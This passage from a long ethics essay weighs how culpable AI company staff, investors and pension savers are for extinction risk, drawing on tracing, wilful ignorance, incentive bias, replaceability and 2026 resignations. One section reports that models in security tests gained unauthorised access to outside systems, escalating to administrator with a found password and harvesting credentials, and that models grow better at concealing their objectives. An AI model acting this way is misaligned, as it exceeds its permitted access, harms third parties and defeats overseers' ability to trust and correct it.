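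Gideon Rosen argued in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that tracing, taken seriously, leaves little blame for anyone. Suppose the manager left the report unopened because she sincerely thought such reports were a waste of time. She is to blame for approving the model only if she is to blame for not knowing what the report said, and she is to blame for that only if she is to blame for leaving it unopened. But she saw nothing wrong with leaving it unopened, so we must ask whether she is to blame for that belief, and look for an earlier failure. On Rosen's view, she is to blame only if there was a moment when she knew what she ought to do, all things considered, and did something else. He thinks we can rarely be confident that there was such a moment, because a person who acts against her own judgement looks much like one who has talked herself into a new judgement just before acting.

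William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 with the example of Mr Potter, the greedy banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter may sincerely believe that his ruthlessness is just good business. FitzPatrick still blames him, because Potter could reasonably have been expected to know better and failed to through arrogance, laziness and contempt for other people's views. Potter is to blame even if he never knowingly refused to reconsider. Elizabeth Harman goes further and argues that a false moral belief can itself be blameworthy if it comes from not caring enough about the people affected.

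Alexander Guerrero's reply in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* (2007) is more useful here. He argues that someone who is unsure whether killing a creature would be seriously wrong can be to blame for killing it without good reason. Few AI engineers are certain that their work is wrong, which Rosen's argument requires for blame, but many have doubts. On Guerrero's view, those doubts are enough to make them blameworthy for continuing without good reason.

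Rosen's argument is strongest for people who had no reason to question what they were doing. Staff who hear colleagues warn of disaster every week do have a reason, whatever they conclude about the warnings.

### Choosing not to find out

Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car over the border from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He had seen the compartment but claimed not to know what was in it. The court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is not so. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court added that the person must take deliberate steps to avoid learning the truth.

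Lawyers often justify this rule by saying that wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge, but Alexander Sarch, in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), thinks this is only sometimes true. He argues that people have a duty to inform themselves reasonably before they do something that may harm others, and that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only when the breach of that duty is serious enough. A courier who could easily have looked inside his package is close to a knowing smuggler, while one whose employer would have shot him for looking is much less culpable.

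A product manager is wilfully ignorant if she suspects that a safety test has gone badly and asks the testers to send her the results after the launch. A fund manager is too if he expects the chapter on safety to be alarming and tells his analysts to leave it out of their report. Given the stakes and how easily they could have looked, both are nearly as culpable as people who know, under Sarch's test. But an engineer may also lack information because her company tells each team only what its own task requires. Unless she suspects that something is wrong, she isn't avoiding the information, and the blame belongs to whoever set up the arrangement.

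### What insiders had heard by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, employees of frontier AI companies could hardly have avoided knowing that some of their companies' experts feared a catastrophe. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". One Anthropic employee answered in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (giving models the right goals), then put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The State of AI quoted him as adding that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

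Staff at other companies made similar statements. The Irish Times reports that Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and that Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Employees at Meta also discussed Coxon's posts. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and in September Dario Amodei called for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

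Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Anthropic mentioned concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, weaponised it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company acknowledged that such concerns exist even "within our organization".

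*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Four of its models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight. But it also warned that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan). Anthropic makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will work, according to NDTV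 Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

The filing is more guarded than Hubinger's post. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on Politico, reports that Anthropic attributes the existential warning to researchers and policymakers. In his review of the filing on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company plays down the danger. He also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it will take part in "pacing the frontier", a phrase employees also used as the title of a letter, only together with its rivals.

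In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, the passages on xAI's Grok deal mainly with lawsuits, regulators and reputation, and do not mention extinction. The company warned that third parties may use its AI for "activities that threaten people's safety, financial security, or mental well-being on- or offline". It also disclosed investigations into allegations that people had used its products to make explicit images without consent, including sexualised images of children.

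Those allegations concern harm that may already have happened, so a SpaceX investor who read about them needed to rely less on forecasts than an Anthropic investor who read about extinction. Investors also had other sources of information. Before the listing, several safety groups signed a letter about the company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who co-wrote the letter, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among frontier developers.

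### What a warning to investors does

Risk factors are meant to help investors decide what to do with their own money. In the introduction to its list, SpaceX warns investors that they could lose "part or all" of their investment. Anthropic likewise said runaway development "could adversely affect our business". Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist quoted by Boston 25 News, praised American disclosure rules for making the risks clear to people who might invest "their hard-earned money" in a company.

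The warnings also protect the company from later legal claims, as Wang (2026) explains in a Reuters report on SpaceX. American securities law lets people who bought shares sue over false or missing statements in the offering documents. People who bought no shares cannot sue on this basis, even if the documents describe a danger to their lives.

Extinction is the least useful item on the list for an investor who cares only about returns, because no alternative investment would do any better. Mowshowitz remarks on thezvi that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. The investor has more reason to worry about a disaster that bankrupts the company but leaves her alive. Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. In that case, she could lose her money,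 and there might not be enough to compensate the victims.

A risk warning in a company's registration statement is also evidence of what people knew. Officers and directors sign the statement, so they can hardly claim later that nobody had thought of the danger, and neither can an investor who read it. The warning weakens a shareholder's complaint about losing money, but it strengthens everyone else's complaint that the company and its backers knowingly took the risk.

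The extinction warning in Anthropic's filing is not conclusive evidence that the company expects extinction, because lawyers list every risk they can think of. The list is also too long for most people to read. Mills reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours. Still, the extinction warning made headlines on the day of the filing, so an Anthropic investor who followed the news could have learned of it without reading the document.

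### The researcher, the share buyer and the saver

A researcher at Anthropic who has read the internal test results knows both the general danger and the condition of the model she is working on, like the plant's engineer, who had examined the tank himself. If the company releases a model without a test it needs, she may be one of a few dozen people who know.

Someone who bought Anthropic shares in November after reading the warning knows much less. She knows that the company and some of its staff consider a catastrophe possible, but she doesn't know whether a given model was ready to release and has no way to check. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said the company was "asking investors to fund a race" while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. If she read that and bought the shares because she expected Anthropic to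 win the race, she consciously accepted the risk. If she bought them because she thought Anthropic was the most careful competitor, she was aware of the same risk but had a reason that might justify the purchase, if it was well founded.

The saver whose pension fund holds the shares may know as much about the danger as the buyer does, since Coxon's resignation was news around the world, but she may not know that she owns part of Anthropic. Lepora and Goodin hold that people are responsible for a contribution only if they knew or should have known they were making one, and it is doubtful that she should have known. She could find out in an evening by reading her fund's annual report, but she also owns small stakes in several thousand other companies, and nobody can investigate them all. If she learns of the holding from a newspaper, she loses this excuse, although she could still do very little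 about it.

The office manager's case is harder to judge. She has heard as many warnings as the researcher but can't evaluate the technical arguments, so she has to decide whom to trust. She can reasonably rely on the company's experts when they agree that a model is safe. But when the head of alignment science says there is no plan for superintelligence, relying on the experts no longer gives her reason to feel reassured.

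### The sceptical engineer

Many informed people reject the catastrophic forecasts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving people time to learn to control it. An engineer who agrees with them holds a sincere view that isn't obviously unreasonable.

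The sceptic needs an excuse only if he is wrong, because if he is right there is no reckless gamble with human survival for him to share in. If he is wrong, the Model Penal Code would not treat him as reckless about extinction, because he wasn't aware of the risk. It would not treat him as wilfully ignorant either, because it makes an exception for people who actually believe the fact in question is false. He could at most be negligent, and only if a reasonable person in his place would have seen the danger.

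Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone must still be very confident to see no serious risk. Suppose he thinks the chance of extinction is zero, but allows a 5 percent chance that Hubinger, who puts it at 10 percent, understands the matter better. His own estimate should then be 0.5 percent, or 40 million expected deaths. To get below one in 100,000, he would have to give Hubinger less than one chance in 10,000 of being right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the typical AI expert put it at 3 percent. Even the lower figure amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Most doubters therefore cannot say that they saw no risk worth considering.

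These figures are guesses, and an engineer may fairly decline to defer to them if he has looked at the reasons behind them. If he has read the best case for danger and can explain where he thinks it fails, he has met his duty to inquire, even if he turns out to be mistaken. He is like an inspector who tested the tank with a good instrument that gave a false reading. An engineer who laughs at the idea because his friends do, on evidence he would never accept for the safety of a bridge, is closer to Mr Potter.

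In either case, his scepticism about extinction doesn't apply to every risk in the prospectus. He can think superintelligence is a fantasy and still know that models have broken into other organisations' computers. If he helps release a model that he knows will make such break-ins easier, his opinion of LeCun doesn't affect his culpability.

### How pay shapes belief

The engineer may also have had a financial reason to doubt the risks. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer (1995) had pairs of students bargain over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Both students read the same documents, and the researchers offered a bonus for correctly predicting what a real judge had awarded. Students playing the injured motorcyclist predicted larger awards than those playing the defendant. When the students learned their roles before reading the documents, 28 percent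 of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned them afterwards. People seem to read evidence differently once they know which conclusion would suit them.

Incentives can bias what people privately believe as well as what they say. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) asked participants to value a company on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. Participants' private estimates favoured their client even when they were paid for accuracy. In an experiment by Guy Mayraz (2011), participants predicted the price of wheat from charts. "Farmers", who would earn more if the price was high, predicted higher prices than "bakers", who would earn more if it was low, and larger rewards for accuracy didn't seem to reduce the bias.

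In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong checked whether managers who packaged American mortgages into securities had sold their own homes before the crash of 2007 and 2008. On the whole they had not, and many had bought larger or second homes near the peak. The managers seem to have believed in the market they were selling, so they may not have committed fraud, even though the mortgages were just as risky.

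None of these studies tested AI staff. The laboratory experiments were short and involved small sums, whereas an AI employee may have tens of millions of dollars at stake for years. That could make the bias much stronger, or the importance of the question could make people more careful. Any study of AI staff would also have to account for selection, because people who consider AI harmless are more likely to apply for the job.

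A financial stake doesn't always encourage scepticism about the danger, either. Anthropic recruits people who take the danger seriously, and it presents safety as a reason to buy its products. An employee there can believe in a 10 percent chance of extinction without threatening the value of her shares. Giving up the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race could cost her money, so the same experiments give her a reason to distrust that belief.

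People don't choose such biases and usually can't feel them, so it makes little sense to blame them for the bias itself. But a person who knows how the bias works can guard against it. She can form her view before she sees the offer letter, write down what evidence would make her quit, or ask someone with no shares to check her reasoning. If she does none of this with $44 million at stake, she has failed to inquire, much like the doctor who neglected his journal.

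### When taking the danger seriously looks worse

Tying blame to awareness has the awkward result that an engineer who worries about extinction is far more culpable for staying than a sceptical colleague who does the same work. Suppose their work raises the existing risk of extinction by one part in a million. If she puts that risk at 10 percent and he puts it at 0.01 percent, then in a population of 8 billion her estimate implies 800 expected deaths from the work, and his implies 0.8. A company could then make its staff less blameworthy by hiring people who had never thought about the danger. SpaceX, whose passages on Grok do not mention extinction, would also look better than Anthropic, which warned of it.

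Part of this result is correct. If two doctors prescribe a drug that may kill the patient, the one who knows the danger is more to blame, unless she has a better reason for prescribing it. This gives doctors no reason to avoid learning about drugs, because a doctor who avoids learning is to blame for that instead. Similarly, the sceptic is less to blame than the worried engineer only if he formed his view by considering the evidence honestly.

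Recklessness also means disregarding a risk. A researcher who thinks the danger is above 10 percent and spends his working life trying to reduce it is not disregarding it, though he may be wrong about whether he is helping. The sceptic has no such aim to offset his contribution. Speaking out doesn't add to anyone's blame. Hubinger would have held the same estimate if he had kept it to himself, and by publishing it he gave colleagues, investors and legislators a chance to act on it. An executive who privately holds the same view but reassures the public is just as aware of the risk and also deceives people.

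The result does apply fully to an employee who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, works on making the models more capable, and stays mainly because her shares haven't vested. She might answer that she has influence over the company as long as she works there. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced a group for concerned AI staff, urged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", according to The Irish Times. Leverage is a good reason to stay if she has used it, for instance by objecting to a release or refusing to skip a test. If she can't name a time she used it in three years there, she has little reason to expect that she will in the fourth, when more of her stock will vest.

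## Employees who build, secure or support the systems

Whether an employee has a good reason to stay at a frontier AI company depends partly on her job. A researcher who finds a cheaper way to train large models, a security specialist who protects them from theft and a canteen cook all help the company, but their work doesn't affect the public equally.

### What each job adds to the danger

Capabilities researchers, who make models more powerful, add the most to the risk of extinction. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that the sooner anyone builds AI that could transform the world, the less time people have to learn to control it. Most of the recent progress has come from training larger models on more data with more computing power. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity that publishes the guide, revised it substantially in August 2024. The guide now tells readers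 to avoid jobs in scaling, model design and hardware unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them.

Which job is the most harmful depends on the kind of harm. Product engineers turn finished models into something people will pay for. 80,000 Hours thinks this speeds up AI progress less than work on the models themselves, because the next model will depend more on scale and data than on any app, although revenue from the app helps to fund it. But if the danger is fraud or manipulation, product engineers may matter more than the researchers who trained the model, because product engineers help decide what users can do with it and what the company does with their conversations.

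The charity recommends some jobs even at companies that make the world more dangerous overall. These jobs include research on controlling models, writing the rules for releasing them, and protecting their weights from theft. A security engineer at Meta or xAI could stop a criminal gang from stealing a model, whatever she thinks of her employer's approach to safety. But good security may also make the company more willing to train a more dangerous model.

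80,000 Hours includes human resources and operations, along with scaling, among the jobs to avoid because they make the company more successful. That may be sensible career advice, but it is a poor guide to blame. A cook who earns an ordinary wage from a catering firm has no shares, sees no test results and has no influence over any release. The cook also contributes little to the research, since the researchers would buy lunch elsewhere if the canteen closed. An office manager may contribute almost as little, even if her early stock options have earned her a lot. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that an operations job can reduce risk if it helps a safety team work with the rest of the company.

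The charity 80,000 Hours was more permissive in 2023. It thought that many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm, although it regarded faster progress overall as probably harmful. One reader compared the advice in its guide to recommending work at an oil company, or on the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10 percent chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The guide's author replied that a careful AI company, unlike an oil company, might greatly reduce the danger to humanity. This is a reason to work for a careful company, but it doesn't justify the work of an employee who has no evidence that her company is careful.

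### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for Anthropic in November 2025, and published a long defence of the decision, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future. He also thinks that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. Because he is aware of the risk, he can't plead ignorance and needs a justification for working there.

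His new job was to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. He raises the objection that better instructions may not help much if most of the danger comes from models that disobey them. He replies that a model could also do terrible things by following bad instructions, as King Midas starved because he got exactly what he asked for. The document may also matter for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

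Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can study dangerous models, share what it learns and support regulation with some authority. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. But he admits that this comparison can mislead, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, perhaps something more useful. He also distrusts any argument that relies on the company making sacrifices that would cripple its business.

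He thinks he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. Employees should normally expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, but one person's work can push in a better direction. He believes this of some safety researchers he knows at Anthropic, including Evan Hubinger. He recognises that a job with good effects might still be wrong to take, but his main answer is a strong intuition that these people are acting rightly. That intuition is weak support, because most of us easily think well of people we know and respect.

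Some campaigners think they can best restrain AI development from outside the companies. Carlsmith also wants restraint, but he points out that a pause is useful mainly because it gives researchers time to make AI safer, so somebody must do that research. He has less to say to those who think Anthropic already employs too many people who worry about safety. He sees some benefit in having like-minded colleagues, but says he is "mostly just biting the bullet".

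Before he joined, he dealt with the danger of being silenced. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but not what he writes about AI in general, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If the job still keeps him from writing what he wants, he will see that as a strong reason to leave. He also lists some of his disagreements with Anthropic, so that readers don't take his joining as an endorsement of everything it does.

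Carlsmith's case ultimately rests on the possibility that someone else may build superintelligence anyway. He thinks this is the only viable justification for building it, and that the medical and economic benefits don't justify the present risk. One reader complained that the essay reads like a full justification for refusing the job, and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently.

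Carlsmith's frankness doesn't reduce the risk, but it lets other people check his reasons. Those reasons are incomplete, because he says that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race but doesn't say what would show that the time had come. Until he does, neither he nor his critics can tell when his justification no longer holds.

### Karnofsky on the race

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended the argument from the race in a podcast interview with Wiblin in July 2025. He accepts that joining the race would be wrong if, as many critics think, everybody in the industry would prefer to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He compares this to littering, which is wrong when everyone would be better off if nobody did it. But he thinks too many of the people involved don't want to slow down, because some don't believe in the risks and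 others might accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world in return for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history. He says these people would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew.

He then imagines that everyone who shares his fears stays away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow slightly, which he would welcome, but the harm from losing careful people would outweigh that benefit. A company at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, press those rivals to improve by recruiting people who want a responsible employer, and tell the world what powerful models can do.

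Events since then have weakened Karnofsky's description of the rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Meta as well as Anthropic, called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In September, chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. Signing a letter or calling for restraint is much easier than delaying a model, so Karnofsky may still be right about what the companies will do. But he can no longer assume that hardly anyone at other companies would want a coordinated slowdown.

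Karnofsky also has a large financial interest in the answer. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and a co-founder. He co-founded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and the charity discloses the connection in its guide. These ties don't refute his argument, but they are a reason to check his account of Anthropic's rivals against the views of people with less at stake.

### Whether safety research makes matters worse

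If Karnofsky is right, safety researchers have the best reason of anyone to work at these companies. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns against the development of advanced AI, thinks their research does more harm than good. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (early 2024), Ellen argues that safety methods can't keep up while other engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. The methods also make models more useful, and therefore easier to sell. Managers under commercial pressure can move safety staff to other work and dismiss those who refuse. A company that looks serious about safety also finds it easier to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

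80,000 Hours partly agrees that safety research can speed up AI development. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Many researchers regard it as a safety technique, but it arguably accelerated the whole field, because people are more likely to buy a model that does what they ask. The charity still guesses that a lot of such research reduces risk overall.

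Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the charity's original guide, told Ellen that working at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Ellen objected that the charity also advertises such jobs on its website, where people can apply without reading the guide's warnings.

Another reader argued that if a careful person turns down a safety job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. The company will still use its safety team for publicity, the reader said, but will have one fewer employee arguing for caution. This reader thought even capabilities jobs were worth taking, because colleagues may dismiss a safety researcher's worries more easily than an engineer's. Ellen objects that arguments of this kind cover only one person's decision. He says that if organisations like 80,000 Hours stopped recommending AI companies, a whole community would start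 to question the work. He would rather the companies hired less talented people.

Both may be right, because they are discussing different decisions. One applicant affects who fills one post, while a charity with thousands of readers affects how many good applicants there are and what they think of the industry. The argument that someone less careful would otherwise take the job therefore supports accepting an offer better than it supports advertising the jobs. Even then, the company has to act on the safety researcher's work. If it publicises her findings but never changes a model because of them, Ellen's description fits her better than Karnofsky's does.

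### Miller's call for stigma

In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller calls on critics to ostracise and punish those who build, fund or defend advanced AI, including people who do safety work at the companies. He argues that nobody will believe you if you say someone is endangering your children but won't condemn them. He thinks a decade of polite persuasion has failed. He would forgive people who leave the industry, tell the public what they saw and join the campaign against superintelligence.

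Miller also thinks employees do wrong individually as well as collectively, because the companies pay them so much that they ignore their own qualms. To prove this about a particular engineer, he would have to show that she had qualms and would have refused the same work at an ordinary salary. Her high pay doesn't prove it, because companies also pay highly for rare skills, and some engineers would do the work for much less because they love it or believe in it.

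One reader agreed that people in the industry do evil things but denied that they are all evil. In a story from the Talmud, Rabbi Meir prays for local hooligans to die, and his wife, Berurya, tells him to pray for an end to their sins instead. The reader also warned that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller replied that he does want to polarise people while critics still have enough influence to stop the companies. An alignment researcher at OpenAI told him that the tactic would not work and that comparisons with Nazi crimes elsewhere in the discussion were abhorrent.

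People are culpable for what they do, so critics may condemn particular acts, some of them severely, but they can't reach one verdict on everyone who works in AI. Miller's stigma would fall both on an engineer who removed a safety test and on the colleague who reported her. The stigma might still reduce the risk by discouraging thousands of people at once, since a company could not replace them as easily as it could replace one. But the first to leave would probably be those who care most about avoiding wrongdoing.

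### How easily a company could replace someone

The excuse that somebody else would do the work depends on the labour market, so it is stronger for some jobs than others. Suppose one qualified person refuses to work in the industry. Employers then have to offer slightly more to fill the gap. Higher pay attracts some new candidates, but it also leads employers to create fewer posts. In a standard economic model, the share of a job that disappears when one person refuses is:

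*Share of a job lost = D ÷ (D + S)*

When pay rises by 1 percent, the number of posts falls by D percent and the number of qualified candidates rises by S percent. The values in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

| Person who refuses | D | S | Share of a job lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager, whom many people could replace | 1 | 9 | 10 percent |
| Leading researcher | 1 | 0.25 | 80 percent |
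| Leading researcher, if companies will hire at almost any price | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17 percent |

When leading researchers are scarce, a company can't easily find anyone else to do one's job, which raises her pay and weakens her excuse that someone else would do the work. The last row is an exception because the company is so rich that high pay hardly reduces its hiring. It will keep raising its offers until it attracts a replacement from a university or another industry.

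80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as evidence that a shortage of talent is holding the companies back. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how widely it had made such offers, but an employer would be unlikely to consider paying that much for someone it could quickly replace.

A replacement may also do the work differently. The charity notes that a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the next candidate would probably be a little worse. If the work is harmful, that is a reason to decline the job, since the next candidate would probably do less harm. A capabilities researcher who says she is fully replaceable is claiming that her employer gained nothing by choosing her. Someone offered a safety job has a better reason to accept, because the next candidate might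 approve a test result that she would have questioned.

80,000 Hours also quotes an anonymous adviser who thinks one more researcher hardly matters. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so a worried person who joined them would add only one part in 6,000 to the field's work, and might learn enough to do much more good later. But if the field's work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of extinction, that person's share is about 13,000 expected deaths. The charity is wary of the adviser's argument because people could use it to justify unethical acts. It also thinks common sense counts strongly against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it anyway.

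### What equity adds to a salary

A salary gives an employee a reason not to annoy her managers, and equity makes her richer if the company grows. 80,000 Hours reports that some people stay longer than they think they should because of "golden handcuffs", high pay that rewards staying.

Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but he accepts that his judgement may still suffer. In an online discussion of his essay, one reader argued that this was not enough, and that someone who might have to say a model is unsafe should first make sure that saying so won't cost him a fortune. An Anthropic employee with equity replied that the money had never noticeably affected their advice, and that colleagues' opinions and a prestigious job were much stronger sources of bias. Others answered that people can't notice all their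 own biases, and that other sources of bias don't justify keeping the financial one.

The size of the conflict depends on the decision. Suppose a safety reviewer holds $10 million of stock, and submitting a report that delays a model would lower the share price by 3 percent. She would lose $300,000, but a technology company's share price can easily move that much in a day, so she might hardly notice. If she recommended that the company leave the AI race, she could lose most of the $10 million. The bias is therefore likely to be strongest in the most important decisions.

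Carlsmith agreed in his reply that the conflict was real, but decided to accept the equity for the time being. He wanted to give some of the money away and keep some so that he could have more security, choose later jobs freely, help his family and perhaps raise children. He said he might give up the equity if his role or his view of the situation changed.

He also discussed what companies should do. They could pay all their staff in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash without changing their total pay. If safety staff gave up their equity without compensation, capabilities jobs would pay far more than safety jobs, and researchers who care about both money and safety might move to the more dangerous work. This is a good reason not to expect every safety researcher to make that sacrifice, but it doesn't count against replacing shares with cash of equal value, which a company could do first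 for the people whose approval a new model needs. A cook's shares would matter much less, because a cook makes no decisions that could lower the share price.

### What employees can do about their doubts

Employees who think their company is acting wrongly can object internally. 80,000 Hours expects this to fail often, but thinks managers listen most to people who are good at their jobs. It also warns that someone who argues badly for caution may make caution look foolish.

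Refusing a task is riskier, but it can work if the people refusing are hard to replace. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that nine Google engineers had refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and that Google had postponed the feature. An engineer at an AI company could likewise refuse to remove a safety test. If her manager gives the task to someone else, she has at least not removed the test herself, and a second person has to decide whether to remove it.

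Employees can also act together. In June 2024, 13 current and former workers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked companies not to punish staff for raising safety concerns or require them to stay silent, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. They also asked for an anonymous way to warn regulators and the public, and for a culture that allowed open criticism.

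The letter of July 2026 had about a hundred times as many signatories but asked for less than its critics supposed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories wanted the American government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, not to slow it immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing. Signing does little to excuse someone who goes on making models more dangerous. The signatories would have had real power if they had threatened to stop work, because a company couldn't quickly replace a thousand specialists.

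California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees who report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These whistleblowers may go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can deal with the danger. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer or an office manager may not qualify. It does not cover warnings posted on social media. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

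An older Californian law protects employees more generally if they report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but it helps little when the dangerous conduct is legal. When Ellen urged staff to blow the whistle, a reader objected that there was nothing to reveal, because everyone knew what the companies were trying to build. Ellen answered that insiders could reveal what the public doesn't know, such as which copyrighted or illegal material a company had trained on, or which misuses of its models its managers had kept quiet about.

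### Four resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote in a letter that the world was "in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no specific reason for leaving. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma says he hadn't expected so much attention and only wanted to say an honest goodbye. Outsiders could learn from his letter that a senior safety researcher was troubled, but it contained little they could check or act on.

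In the same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and Global News reports that she feared advertising based on those confidences could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she also wrote that OpenAI might already be abandoning its principles to keep users engaged. She objected to a particular business decision, so readers could judge her objection without an opinion about extinction.

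Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, had made models more capable. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* says he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its knowledge. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had understood but kept racing because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds that Coxon hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected companies under competitive pressure to cut corners.

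Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still has equity in OpenAI.

Giving up shares he had not yet earned is good evidence that he is sincere, but weaker evidence of how culpable he is. His culpability depends on what he believed while he helped to build the models and why he continued. If it is wrong to build them, he took part for three years, in a job that 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid, and his resignation doesn't undo that work.

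The OpenAI equity is a gain from work he now condemns. It gives him a reason to want OpenAI to do well, so criticising the company went against his own interest. A slowdown at Anthropic alone might benefit him, but he criticised both companies and suggested that rivals agree to slow down together. Giving up the shares would not make OpenAI's models safer. But someone who thinks people shouldn't keep the gains from a wrong could still ask him to give up the shares, or at least to sell them when he can and use the proceeds to reduce the danger.

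Coxon's resignation did much more than deprive Anthropic of one researcher. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day or so, according to Mills. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with parts of it but stayed, according to Nolan. Few people who resign can expect such an effect. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists several researchers who left OpenAI with similar concerns in 2024, and the companies went on to build much more powerful models.

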